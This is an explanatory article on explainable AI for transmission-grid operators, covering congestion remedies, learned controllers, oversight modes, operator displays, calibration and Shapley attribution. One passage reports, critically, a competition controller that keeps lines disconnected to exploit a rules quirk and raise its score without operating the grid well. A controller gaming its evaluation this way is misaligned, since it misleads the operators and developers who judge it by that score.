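# Explainable AI for grid operators: what to explain, what to record and how overrides work

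## What does a grid operator do, and what would an AI agent take over?

Explainable AI for grid operators is a field of research and engineering about software that chooses actions on an electricity grid and the information people need to judge those choices. These people are the control room operators at a transmission system operator (TSO), the organisation that runs a high-voltage grid. Researchers call the software an agent, whether it only proposes an action or also carries it out. An explanation here is any information the operator receives about why the agent chose an action, what the action will do, or why the agent did not choose the alternatives.

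Interest in such agents has grown because the operators' work is getting harder. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, and much of it enters the grid far from the people who use it. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) considered it unjustifiable for TSOs to invest in enough spare lines to make this harmless, and expected operators to run the grid closer to its limits instead.

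### Keeping flows within limits

Electricity spreads over every path between producers and consumers, in shares that depend on the layout of the network, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. Each line can carry only so much power before it overheats. If a line stays overloaded, protection equipment disconnects it. The power it carried then moves to other lines, which may also overload, and in the worst case this causes a blackout. Congestion means that a line or transformer carries more power than its limit, or would do so after a fault.

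*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators' work from inside RTE, the French TSO. Operators steer power flows, accommodate maintenance and try to prevent blackouts. They have forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, and suggestions from planners who studied the day in advance. When they suspect a problem, they look for a remedy mostly by hand, entering a candidate action in a simulation tool, checking the resulting flows, and then trying another. They use experience to decide where to start. An operator who moves to an unfamiliar part of the grid can need months of study before that experience is much use there.

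At TenneT, the Dutch TSO, checks for each day begin the evening before, with that day's power forecasts and the limits of each piece of equipment, according to *GridOptions Tool* by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues. The N-0 calculation assumes that everything is in service, and the N-1 calculations repeat it with a different element missing each time. TenneT's control-room teams also run security studies continuously through the day, as DataCentreNews UK reported in *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026).

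The N-1 calculations check whether the grid meets the N-1 rule, which requires it to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Because of this rule, operators spend much of their effort on overloads that have not happened, which complicates explaining their decisions. Every line on the screen may be well below its limit, and the operator still has to act because the failure of one line would overload another.

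Software can estimate the effect of such a failure without solving the whole network again. When a line drops out, a roughly fixed share of its power lands on each other line, and engineers call that share the line-outage distribution factor. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, give the standard relation:

flow on a line after the failure = its flow now + factor × flow now on the line that fails

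The factor comes from a simplified model, the DC approximation, which ignores losses, voltage variation and reactive power (power that swings back and forth between equipment and does no net work). The model is fast enough to screen a long list of failures, and a full alternating-current calculation then checks the important ones.

### Two kinds of remedy

A remedial action is any step that removes or prevents a violation of the limits. Operators can draw on batteries or reduce consumption by a few per cent, but they rely mainly on two other kinds of action.

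A topology action reroutes power by switching lines or busbars. A busbar is the conductor inside a substation to which lines, generators and consumers connect. In the usual simplified model, each substation has two. Power passes between elements on the same busbar, but not between elements on different busbars when the two are separate (*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, 2024). Moving a line from one busbar to the other therefore changes the paths the current can take without changing any power plant's output. Switching is quick and burns no fuel. On part of the Dutch 110 kV grid, Viebahn and colleagues calculated that fairly simple switching plans could often lower the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

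Good configurations are hard to find because there are so many possibilities. Ten elements connected to a substation can be assigned to two busbars in up to 2¹⁰ ways, and these counts multiply across substations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) puts the theoretical upper bound at 2⁵³² configurations for a test grid with 118 substations. NESO, Great Britain's national system operator, reports in its project summary *Network Topology Optimisation* that searching by hand already gets harder once two or three switching actions have to work together.

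Redispatch lowers the output of one power plant and raises the output of another, which shifts the flows between them. Operators understand it well and can adjust it in small steps. But it usually costs money, plants can only change output at a limited rate, and starting one can take hours, so the operator sometimes has to commit before knowing whether the problem will occur.

Redispatch and switching worked better together than either did alone when Fuxjäger and colleagues ran their software on nearly 250 simulated days with congestion. Redispatch alone left 0.68% of the congestion that would have occurred with no action, and switching alone left 5.20%. A balanced setting left 0.39% and needed about a fifth of the redispatch. They then changed the wind that the switching plans had assumed, for instance by 10% everywhere. More than three quarters of the actions still helped, but a small number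 were much worse than doing nothing, and the operator could not have identified those from the original forecast.

### An invented case: the 400 MW line

In this invented example, a line has a limit of 400 MW and carries 320 MW, or 80% of its limit. A neighbouring line carries 300 MW. If the neighbour fails, 40% of its power shifts to the first line, which would then carry 320 + 0.4 × 300 = 440 MW, or 110% of its limit. Nothing is overloaded now, but the grid already breaks the N-1 rule.

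Option A splits a busbar at a nearby substation. The line would then carry 372 MW (93%) after the same failure, and the action has no fuel cost.

Option B redispatches 120 MW. Each megawatt shifted takes 0.5 MW off the line, so the flow after the failure falls by 60 MW to 380 MW (95%). At 60 euros per MWh for two hours, the redispatch costs 120 × 60 × 2 = 14,400 euros.

On these figures option A is cheaper and slightly more effective, but an operator might still choose B. Fuxjäger and colleagues expected real operators to prefer redispatch over some of the less effective switching actions, to limit the number of switching operations. A split busbar also changes how power would flow after every other failure, and the 93% applies to only one contingency out of many.

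### How an agent learns to choose

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what it observes to an action. Researchers train the agent in a simulator because experimenting on a live grid would be too risky. Most use Grid2Op, which RTE developed and made freely available.

The simulator runs a scenario of demand and generation in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives data such as line loads, plant output and the current topology, and it picks an action or does nothing. The simulator works out the new flows and returns a number, the reward, which might be higher when fewer lines are overloaded. If the grid collapses, the run ends early. Over many runs the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that earned more reward. Nobody writes down a reason for any action during this process, so explaining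 one afterwards takes work.

Some agents also simulate sequences of actions before choosing one. AlphaZero, a method DeepMind developed for board games, works this way. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained grid agents of this type for about 40 million steps.

Researchers compare agents in the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, held yearly from 2019 to 2023 and again in 2026. Scores are now high. On a small test grid with 14 substations, the best agent of Zetto and colleagues kept the grid running for 98.43% of the time steps, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) reports an agent that completed 96.7% of the episodes held back for testing. On the 118-substation grid of the 2026 competition, the entry by Krame Kadurha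 and colleagues completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds in both test phases.

That last entry contains no learned policy. It proposes actions using distribution factors and conventional optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and chooses the best. The team tried learned components at three points in earlier versions and found no statistically detectable benefit, though it limits this finding to the models it tested. A control-room agent may therefore choose actions by a procedure written explicitly in its code, which would be much easier to explain than a neural network.

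The same entry shows that a tactic can raise a controller's score without being good grid operation. The competition includes a simulated opponent that disconnects lines without warning. Because of a quirk in the rules, the opponent's attack in a region fails if any of its possible targets there is already out of service, so the controller keeps certain lines disconnected. In the team's own trials, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. The controller completed 706 of 764 scenarios with this tactic and still completed 679 without it. On a real grid, however, an attacker or a storm could still hit a different line, and the operator would then be without the disconnected lines when they were needed.

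Survival is also a weaker standard than the N-1 rule. The 2026 score counts operating costs, blackouts and the use of renewable energy. In principle, an agent can do well on all three while running the grid in states that could not withstand one more failure, if that failure never happens. The simulated grids are also smaller than real transmission networks, which Zetto and colleagues point out have thousands of nodes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes real-world deployment of reinforcement-learning controllers as still limited. The simulator results are good evidence that software can find useful actions quickly, but little evidence of how it would behave in a control room.

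### Who decides and who acts

How much explanation an operator needs depends on what the operator has handed over to the AI. The most developed scheme for classifying this comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for electricity, railway and air traffic control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three modes of interaction between operator and AI.

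| Mode | Who decides | Who acts | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance (the framework's "AI-assisted full human control") | The operator, with analysis and possibly options from the agent | The operator | Compares options, chooses, carries out |
| Teaming ("joint human-AI decision-making") | Operator and agent, in parallel | Either | Follows what the agent is doing and communicates with it in both directions |
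| Supervised autonomous control ("full AI-based control") | The agent, within tasks that the operator assigns | The agent | Directs and watches, and takes over when something fails |

The boundaries between the modes are less clear than they look in the table. In the framework, teaming can also mean that the agent gives specific advice and the operator accepts, rejects or modifies it, which an operator would find hard to tell from assistance. The third mode has a more serious problem. Under the framework, operators ideally don't need to intervene in the autonomous functions, which may be black boxes, but they must be able to step in with fine-grained control if a fault occurs. An operator who has not been following the details would have to notice the fault, understand it and take over within minutes. Marot and colleagues warned of this in 2020, arguing that coordination, responsibility and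 accountability could only reasonably rest with people, and that operators who only watch automation lose the skill they need when it fails.

Choosing an agent's mode is a decision about how people will work with it, which the algorithm does not determine. For an assistant built in 2023, Fuxjäger and colleagues took the winner of the 2022 competition, an agent trained for full autonomy, and kept its policy unchanged but gave an operator the final decision. When software monitoring the simulated grid predicted an overload, the agent searched for remedies and produced a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator could test each candidate in a load-flow simulation, including checks against the N-1 rule, and had to confirm one before it took effect. The developers wrote that the assistant was still a long way from use in a real control room.

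All three modes involve a single operator and a single agent, but several operators usually work on one interconnected grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes simulations in which overall performance began to decline as more of the companies running the grid gained AI. Companies without AI struggled to understand their neighbours' unexpected actions.

### What is in use

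For congestion, the AI tools in real use work in assistance mode. TenneT's GridOptions tool, which is used in a live control room, offers operators a choice of switching plans and leaves every decision to them. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, says more broadly that the first AI-based tools in TSO control rooms remain in assistance mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would explore more advanced modes only after GridOptions has been shown to be reliable, robust and explainable.

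NESO counted 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States with topology-optimisation software that was at least partly developed and operational. Much of that software is conventional, and NESO found only a handful of TSOs in the early stages of using machine learning for topology optimisation. It said existing products were used only in test environments or for limited support in the control room.

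An AI tool already acts automatically under supervision, but on a different task. Swissgrid, the Swiss TSO, has to keep generation and consumption equal at every moment. It does this by activating control energy, which is reserve power bought from suppliers. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, describes how an AI tool called the Optimizer took over this task between January and May 2025. The Optimizer determines how much control energy the grid needs, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without confirmation from the operator, who keeps an overview and regularly checks the results.

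That tool began as decision support, but operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid once brought interns into the control centre to help raise the usage rate. It later solved the problem with full automation, which removed the step that operators had no time for. This is the company's own account, written by a communication manager, and it gives no error rates. Mistakes are probably also less serious in balancing than in congestion management, because a poor choice of offers mostly costs money, while a poor busbar split can overload a line.

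Other work in 2026 is still being tested or released. AI4REALNET has packaged its software for operators as AINETUS, which is now freely available, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. One of its two use cases moves the assistant from simulation to real conditions and includes alerting the operator when gaps in the data rule out full autonomy. *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, describes components tested within the project and a plan to integrate them on a machine at RTE in April 2026. In the United States, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services will test AI for grid operators in the laboratory's own operating centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. No TSO appears to let a learned agent switch lines or order redispatch to relieve congestion without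 an operator's confirmation.

### Explaining the model and explaining the grid

Suppose an agent proposes option A in the invented case and the operator asks why. One kind of answer is about the grid: if the neighbouring line fails, this line goes to 110%; splitting the busbar brings that down to 93%; the alternative costs 14,400 euros. An engineer with a load-flow program could give this answer without knowing anything about the agent. The other kind is about the model and identifies the inputs and calculations that led the agent to pick A.

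A description of an option's benefits and an explanation of why the agent chose it can both be accurate and have little in common. Zetto and colleagues found that their agents learned fastest when they received only the line loads, and performed best when the reward depended only on whether the grid survived. An agent built this way has no data on fuel prices. Telling the operator that option A saves 14,400 euros would be true and useful, but the saving could not have been the agent's reason for choosing it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation reflects what determined the choice.

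The competition entry that keeps lines disconnected is a clearer example. A display of that action would correctly show the resulting loadings, but not that the controller opened the lines to stop a simulated opponent from attacking.

For an operator who confirms each action, understanding the grid situation may matter more than understanding the agent's reasoning. If the load flow is right and the N-1 check covers every failure, the action is sound however the agent chose it. When the agent acts by itself, a supervisor who cannot check each action has to judge when the agent is likely to go wrong. An accurate load-flow result for the present case is little help in judging whether the agent will go wrong in the next one.

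## What does an operator need to see before accepting or rejecting an action?

Before confirming an action, an operator needs to know what is wrong, what the action will do, what the alternatives are, why the operator's own plan would not do as well, how certain the figures are, and what happens if the action fails. Most of the answers are about the grid, and only a few are about the agent's inner workings.

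*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), from TenneT and Delft University of Technology, takes the closest look at how operators work through such questions. It reports on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud about their decisions. According to Koster's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster watched eight operators over two half-shifts and talked with four of them. Koster asked questions only in quiet moments, to avoid disturbing critical work, so the operators explained their most hectic decisions afterwards. The study covered one control room for the equivalent of a single working day, and Viebahn also helped develop GridOptions, so it is better evidence of how operators work than of how good the tool is.

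### How much time is there?

In those sessions, decisions depended heavily on the time available and on how far the operator could trust the forecast. The two move in opposite directions. A day ahead, the operator has hours to think but does not know how windy it will be. During an outage the measurements show where the problem is, but there may be only minutes to act. Koster and colleagues draw this as a sketch without measured values, so it is best read as a rule of thumb. They then propose a different way of working for each timeframe:

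- **Real time.** The operator needs one workable plan quickly. The operator narrows the search, for instance to one region and less than five minutes of computing, and the software returns options that would also withstand the loss of a further element.
- **Intraday.** The forecast is usable but may still change. Operator and software build a set of staggered plans, with further steps ready if congestion gets worse, and compare them on cost and risk.
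- **Day-ahead.** Forecasts may disagree about where congestion will occur, so committing to a plan is premature. The operator compares scenarios and looks for a plan that works in several of them.

Nobody has yet tested these designs in operation. The observations behind them suggest that explanations can hinder operators under pressure. When congestion was acute, operators sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading, and information about longer-term strategy hindered them.

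### What is wrong?

One event during the fieldwork shows how much effort answering this question can take. A branch of the grid rose to 110% of its limit, although the forecast showed no congestion there. The operator waited and prepared a backup plan. When the load reached 120%, alarms confirmed that the problem was urgent. The operator simulated two switching options, but neither reduced the overload enough, and redispatch would have taken too long. The operator then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left that area without N-1 security, and ordered redispatch from two producers as a lasting remedy. The cause emerged only after that. A facility that had declared an output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

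The operator could act safely without knowing the cause of the overload. The operator immediately needed to know which element was overloaded, how far over its limit it was, and whether the overload was getting worse. For an N-1 problem, the display also has to show which failure would cause the overload. The cause matters a little later, because it helps the operator judge how long the problem will last and whether it will come back.

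The existing forecasts ran only every one to three hours and included no reasons, so operators pieced an explanation together from weather, market prices, maintenance schedules and live measurements, each in a separate system. The thesis suggests that AI could continuously compare forecasts with measurements. In this case, an automatic note reading "declared 0 MW, measured 70 MW" would probably have helped the operator more than any account of an agent's reasoning.

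*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, including staff of RTE and TenneT) adds that operators need to know which remedies are available at that moment. Some switches, for example, need a cooldown period before they can operate again.

People can also describe the same problem at several levels. Koster and colleagues use six from the Joint Control Framework, a scheme for mapping work that people and machines share. The examples here apply these levels to the hypothetical 400 MW line.

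| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Location and state of equipment | The line carries 320 MW and the busbar coupler is closed |
| Implementation | A specific plan and its practical limits | The order of switching steps, and who must be on site |
| Generic | A plan that operators can reuse and adjust | "Split this substation when the north-south flow is high" |
| Values | Performance measures and trade-offs | 93% loading without redispatch, or 95% for 14,400 euros |
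| Goals | What the operator is trying to achieve | Avoid the overload and keep a backup plan |
| Frames | What kind of situation this is | Congestion, and not a voltage problem or planned maintenance |

In the proposed designs, real-time work mostly concerns a specific plan, intraday work concerns trade-offs, and day-ahead work concerns goals and how the problem is framed. A correct explanation can still fail to answer the operator's question if it addresses a different kind of decision. A list of switch positions helps an operator who needs to know which breaker to open, but an operator deciding whether the plan is worth the trouble needs to see how its cost compares with the risk.

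### What will this action do?

Load-flow software can answer this by simulating the grid with the action in place, and the simulated consequences then serve as the explanation.

In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) ask for three sets of results: before any action, after the switching alone, and after the switching together with any other remedies, such as redispatch. Each set should cover the grid with everything in service and under the worst single failure. The second set shows the operator what the switching contributes by itself. Without it, a useless busbar split could look effective when redispatch produced all of the improvement. Gardner and colleagues also want the results drawn on the substation layout, with the changed switches highlighted.

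Simulated consequences cover only what the simulation includes. Gardner and colleagues list constraints that topology optimisers cannot directly take into account, including short-circuit currents, system stability, switch wear, staff availability, the order of switching steps, and procedures for restoring the grid after a blackout. TSOs normally deal with many of these by keeping to a familiar default topology, so a new topology means checking them again. This is why experts in Germany still choose most topology actions. Even when every loading on the screen is green, the operator needs to know which constraints the software did not check.

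### What else is possible?

Most explainable AI begins with a recommendation and then justifies it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this encourages people either to follow the recommendation blindly or to ignore it. He proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people narrow down the options and then gives evidence for and against whichever option they want to examine, without necessarily recommending one.

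This differs from a contrastive explanation, which answers "why A and not B?" and usually gives the strengths of A and the weaknesses of B, but leaves out the weaknesses of A. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists to show why A's weaknesses matter. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best decisions came from those who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

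Koster and colleagues say that the GridOptions tool works in this spirit. Its first version, as Viebahn and colleagues describe it, covers nine substations and compares strategies, each of which fixes the topology for every time step of a day. It scores a strategy on five objectives:

- the line loading with everything in service;
- the line loading after a single failure;
- the number of times the topology changes during the day;
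- the number of open busbar couplers (the switches that join two busbars);
- the amount of switching that each change requires.

No strategy is best on all five, because lower loading usually takes more switching. The software therefore draws many random sets of weights. For each set it finds the strategies with the lowest total cost, which it adds up over the day:

cost = w₁ × loading + w₂ × loading after a failure + w₃ × changes + w₄ × open couplers + w₅ × switching

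Putting all the weight on limiting switching produces a plan that barely changes the grid, while shifting most of it to limiting line loading after a failure leads to more switching and lower line loading.

This produces far too many strategies for anyone to read. The software groups them by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group: the best on each objective, the best on average, and those with the fewest changes. About 20 to 30 remain for each day, differing in where they intervene as well as in their scores. The program that TenneT's operators already use for load flows then runs a full alternating-current calculation on each one. The operator sees a table with the highest loadings for each time step, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. They can open any strategy to see the result for each single failure.

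"Evidence for and against" overstates what the table provides. An operator can use its figures as evidence, but the first version's objectives don't include redispatch costs or voltage, so the operator has to consider those separately.

Another reason to offer several options is that the best one on paper may break a rule missing from the software. Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, generated 100 topologies for each test grid, all within 5% of the lowest generation cost. On the 118-bus grid, most of these spread the load better than the cheapest topology, but few or none did better on the number of switches changed or on whether operators could carry out the switching in a safe order. Offering several options helps only if they differ in ways that matter to the operator. The feedback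 in this study came from formulas, so it does not show what real operators would prefer.

### Do more options help?

More options take more time to read. If a day has 24 steps and the table shows four figures for each, 25 strategies come to 2,400 figures. Colours and sorting make this manageable, but the operator also has to understand a strategy thoroughly before using it on a real grid. Viebahn and colleagues found that a new set of strategies every day could overload operators and took too long to compute. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the software tested against each day's forecast. The team planned to revise the list with the operators about once a month. Operators could become familiar with the strategies, but they had less variety to choose from, and the best plan for an unusual day might not be on the list.

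Miller accepts that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) includes critical infrastructure among the suitable fields, provided there is time to explore. Day-ahead and intraday congestion management fit that description well. When an outage leaves only minutes to decide, a short list of plans or even a single plan is probably better.

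*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price classes but no prediction. The second group's judgments matched the model's wrong predictions less often (53% against 74%), but also differed from its correct predictions more often (24% against 18%). The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took. Because the study used only three options, it is weak evidence about how people would read a list of 25.

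The experiment also favoured caution, because the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. If the percentages stayed the same for a more accurate model, the group without a recommendation would make fewer of these errors only while the model was right less than about 76% of the time. Above that, the correct advice it turned down would outweigh the wrong advice it avoided. People would probably behave differently with a better model, so the 76% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that withholding a recommendation from operators leads to more of these errors if the agent is usually right. The evidence also misled participants about one house, where it pointed to the wrong price class and every participant chose that class.

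### The 400 MW line as a comparison

For the invented 400 MW line, a display of this kind would show both remedies alongside the option of waiting. Suppose option A moves two lines to the other busbar and then opens the coupler. Moving each line means closing one switch and opening another, so option A takes five steps, including opening the coupler. The loadings after other failures are also invented.

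| | A: split the busbar | B: redispatch 120 MW | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line loading if the neighbour fails | 93% | 95% | 110% |
| Highest loading after any other failure | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Cost | No fuel cost | 14,400 euros | Nothing now |
| Switching steps | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | Five steps back, after a new N-1 check | Plants return at a limited rate; the money already spent is lost | Both remedies stay open while there is time |

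Option A looked slightly more effective when the only figure was the loading after the neighbour's failure, but its highest loading across all failures is 97%, compared with 95% for B. The operator has to decide whether two percentage points and five fewer switching steps are worth 14,400 euros. A load-flow calculation can't settle this because the answer depends on priorities.

The table should include waiting because operators sometimes choose it. According to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, they may temporarily accept loadings of 100–120% in the N-1 calculation, knowing that certain single failures would then cause an overload. They accept higher loadings on overhead lines, which cool better than underground cables. They may also wait because they expect, based on the price forecast, that producers will soon reduce output on their own.

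To compare waiting with the other two options, the operator needs to know how likely the neighbour is to fail and how bad that would be. If the failure would cause 10 million euros of damage, redispatch pays for itself once the chance of failure during those two hours is above 14,400 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 1 in 700. Mussi and colleagues describe operators weighing probability against impact in this way. The calculation can show how urgent the problem is, but it does not make waiting compliant, because the N-1 rule applies however unlikely the failure is.

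### Why not my own plan?

An experienced operator often has a plan in mind before the software shows anything. If the software doesn't propose that plan, the display should show whether the plan breaks a limit, scores worse than the proposal, or was never considered. GridOptions, for example, considers only topologies with at most three open couplers, so it would leave out a plan that opens four, however good that plan was.

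It is most convincing to run the operator's own plan through the same simulation as the other options and show the results side by side. Viebahn and colleagues required new strategies to be compared with those operators already knew. Gardner and colleagues built a prototype in which the user can change the proposed switching, lock the parts worth keeping and run the optimisation again.

The researchers tested this on a 12-hour period on a 120-bus test grid. The optimiser's first schedule contained 76 switching actions, because it kept alternating between two topologies that performed almost equally well. The researchers fixed one of them and simplified another, which cut the number to 10 and made the optimiser's overall score only 0.2% worse. The optimiser could not have chosen this final schedule at the start, so when an operator asks "why not my own plan?", the answer can be that the operator's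 plan is better. But the researchers played the operator's part themselves and picked a case that suited the method, so the gain may not be as large in a control room.

### How certain is this?

An operator can't tell from a figure such as "90% certain" alone whether it describes the forecast or the agent's confidence in its choice. Forecast uncertainty is about what will happen on the grid, where the wind may be stronger than expected or a plant may not produce what it declared. The agent's confidence is how strongly it prefers one action over the others, given the data it received. An agent can be very confident in an action that suits the forecast even when the forecast is wrong. It can also be undecided between two actions that would both work well.

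Forecast uncertainty is best shown as a range of consequences. Suppose the forecast flow on the neighbouring line in the invented case is 300 MW, but the actual flow could be between 250 and 350 MW. Without action, the flow on the first line after the failure would be between 320 + 0.4 × 250 = 420 MW and 320 + 0.4 × 350 = 460 MW, or 105–115% of its limit. If each remedy reduces the flow by the same amount as before, the line would be at 88–98% of its limit with option A and 90–100% with option B. Both options still keep the line within its limit, but B leaves no margin at the top of the range, which an operator could not see from the single figure of 95%.

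The agent's confidence is harder to interpret. A neural-network policy often gives each action a probability, which training raises for actions that earned reward in the simulator. This training doesn't ensure that actions given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten, so displaying that number as "90% confidence" could mislead the operator. Feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the choice, doesn't show how likely the choice is to be right either.

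Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. Out of 200 proposals marked "80%", about 160 should be right. If only 120 are, the true rate is 60% and the system is overconfident. Developers first have to define "right" in a way they can check. For example, an action could count as right if it kept every line within its limits when the N-1 calculation was repeated with the measured flows.

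Le and colleagues graded their participants with the Brier score, which can also be used to grade software. It is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower is better. An answer given with a stated probability of 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. If the system is right 80% of the time when it states 80%, its average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it is right only 60% of the time, the average rises to 0.28.

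Good calibration is useful, but an operator also needs to know which proposals to doubt. A system that attaches "80%" to every proposal and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help the operator distinguish good proposals from bad ones. Calibration can also fail during severe disturbances, when operators most need it. Developers can check it over thousands of ordinary hours but only a few severe disturbances, so a figure that is accurate on ordinary days may be far off during a storm.

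### What if it fails?

An action can fail because a switch does not move, a producer delivers less than the operator ordered, or the forecast was wrong. In the event at TenneT, the first redispatch order did not give enough relief and the operator had to place a second. A display should therefore show what the operator can still do if the action fails, and by when. GridOptions marks the elements that operators cannot switch remotely. For these, the operator may have to allow time for someone to travel to the substation.

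Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action needs. Suppose the operator of the 400 MW line has to restore N-1 security by 15:00. If the busbar split takes 10 minutes and redispatch takes 45, the last times to decide are 14:50 for option A and 14:15 for option B. An operator who waits until 14:30 has only A left. To keep B as a backup, the operator has to start A by 14:05, so that it is clear by 14:15 whether A has worked. A display that gave 14:50 as the limit for A would be correct, but an operator who waited until then would have no time left for B. If the agent acts by itself, any veto window (the time in which the operator can stop an announced action) also has to end before these limits.

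The operator also needs to know how to tell when a plan is no longer working. In the intraday design by Koster and colleagues, the software keeps recalculating the adopted plan as new forecasts arrive, and it alerts the operator when the plan's limits are exceeded. Mussi and colleagues ask for clear notifications and a way back to manual control when the AI system itself fails.

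## How can the reasons of a learned controller be extracted?

A load-flow calculation shows what an action would do to the grid, but not why the agent chose it. In a neural network, the choice depends on thousands of numerical weights, and engineers cannot find the reasons by reading them, so researchers use indirect methods. Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a choice. Policy distillation copies the network's behaviour into a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in the grid that would have changed the agent's choice.

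### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution often uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a team fairly among its members. Here the members are the agent's inputs, and the winnings are its score for an action. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the score when the agent receives only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every such set. The second bracket is the change in the score when the agent also receives input i. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result equal the average change over every order in which the agent could receive its inputs.

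Suppose the neighbour of the invented 400 MW line has now failed, so the line carries 440 MW, or 110% of its limit. An invented agent has two inputs, the loading of the line and the outage status of the neighbour. It gives option A, the busbar split, these scores:

| Inputs the agent knows | Score for option A |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Line loading | 0.50 |
| Outage status | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

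The agent can receive the two inputs in two orders, each with a weight of ½. Line loading raises the score by 0.30 if it comes first (from 0.20 to 0.50) and by 0.60 if it comes second (from 0.30 to 0.90), so its share is the average, 0.45. Outage status raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.40 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The two shares sum to 0.70, which is the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

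Shapley values always add up in this way, which makes them easy to show as a bar chart, but the chart doesn't show how the inputs interact. Loading alone raises the score by 0.30, and outage status alone raises it by 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when the agent has both inputs, and the formula splits it equally between them. An agent that scored 0.65 on loading alone and 0.45 on outage status alone would produce the same chart, even though it would favour splitting the busbar much more strongly when it had only one input.

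The chart also shows only what contributed to A's score, while the operator may have asked why the agent preferred A to another option. Suppose the score for option B, redispatch, rises by 0.30, with a share of 0.40 for loading and −0.10 for outage status. An engineer can explain the preference by subtracting B's shares from A's. Loading favours A by only 0.05, while outage status favours it by 0.35. Outage status therefore accounts for most of the preference for A, even though loading contributed most to A's score.

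### Filling in the missing inputs

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of n inputs. That is four scores for two inputs and about 137 billion for 37. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that estimate these values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, scores a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear formula to the results, whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

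A neural network needs a value for every input, so SHAP replaces each "unknown" input with values from background states and averages the resulting scores. *XRL-LLM* (2026), which explains a voltage controller with 37 inputs, used 80 samples for each explanation and condensed 50 background states into 15 typical ones.

This replacement is the method's main weakness on a power grid, because the inputs depend on each other physically. When SHAP keeps the loading of 110% but takes the outage status from a normal day, the network receives a state in which the neighbour is in service and the line still carries 440 MW, although it would carry only 320 MW at the example's demand. Other combinations are impossible at any demand, such as a line that is out of service but 75% loaded. The network was not trained on such states, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, but SHAP still includes those scores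 in the shares.

Engineers can avoid impossible states by filling in only values that could occur together with the known inputs, but the formula can then credit an input that the agent does not use. Suppose an agent ignores outage status, and its score rises from 0.20 to 0.90 when it is given a loading of 110%. If the outage always produces that loading, the filled-in loading is 110% whenever the outage is known, so the score with outage status alone is also 0.90. The formula then gives each input 0.35, half of the total rise. Which version to use depends on whether the user wants to know what the network responds to or which information is associated with its choice.

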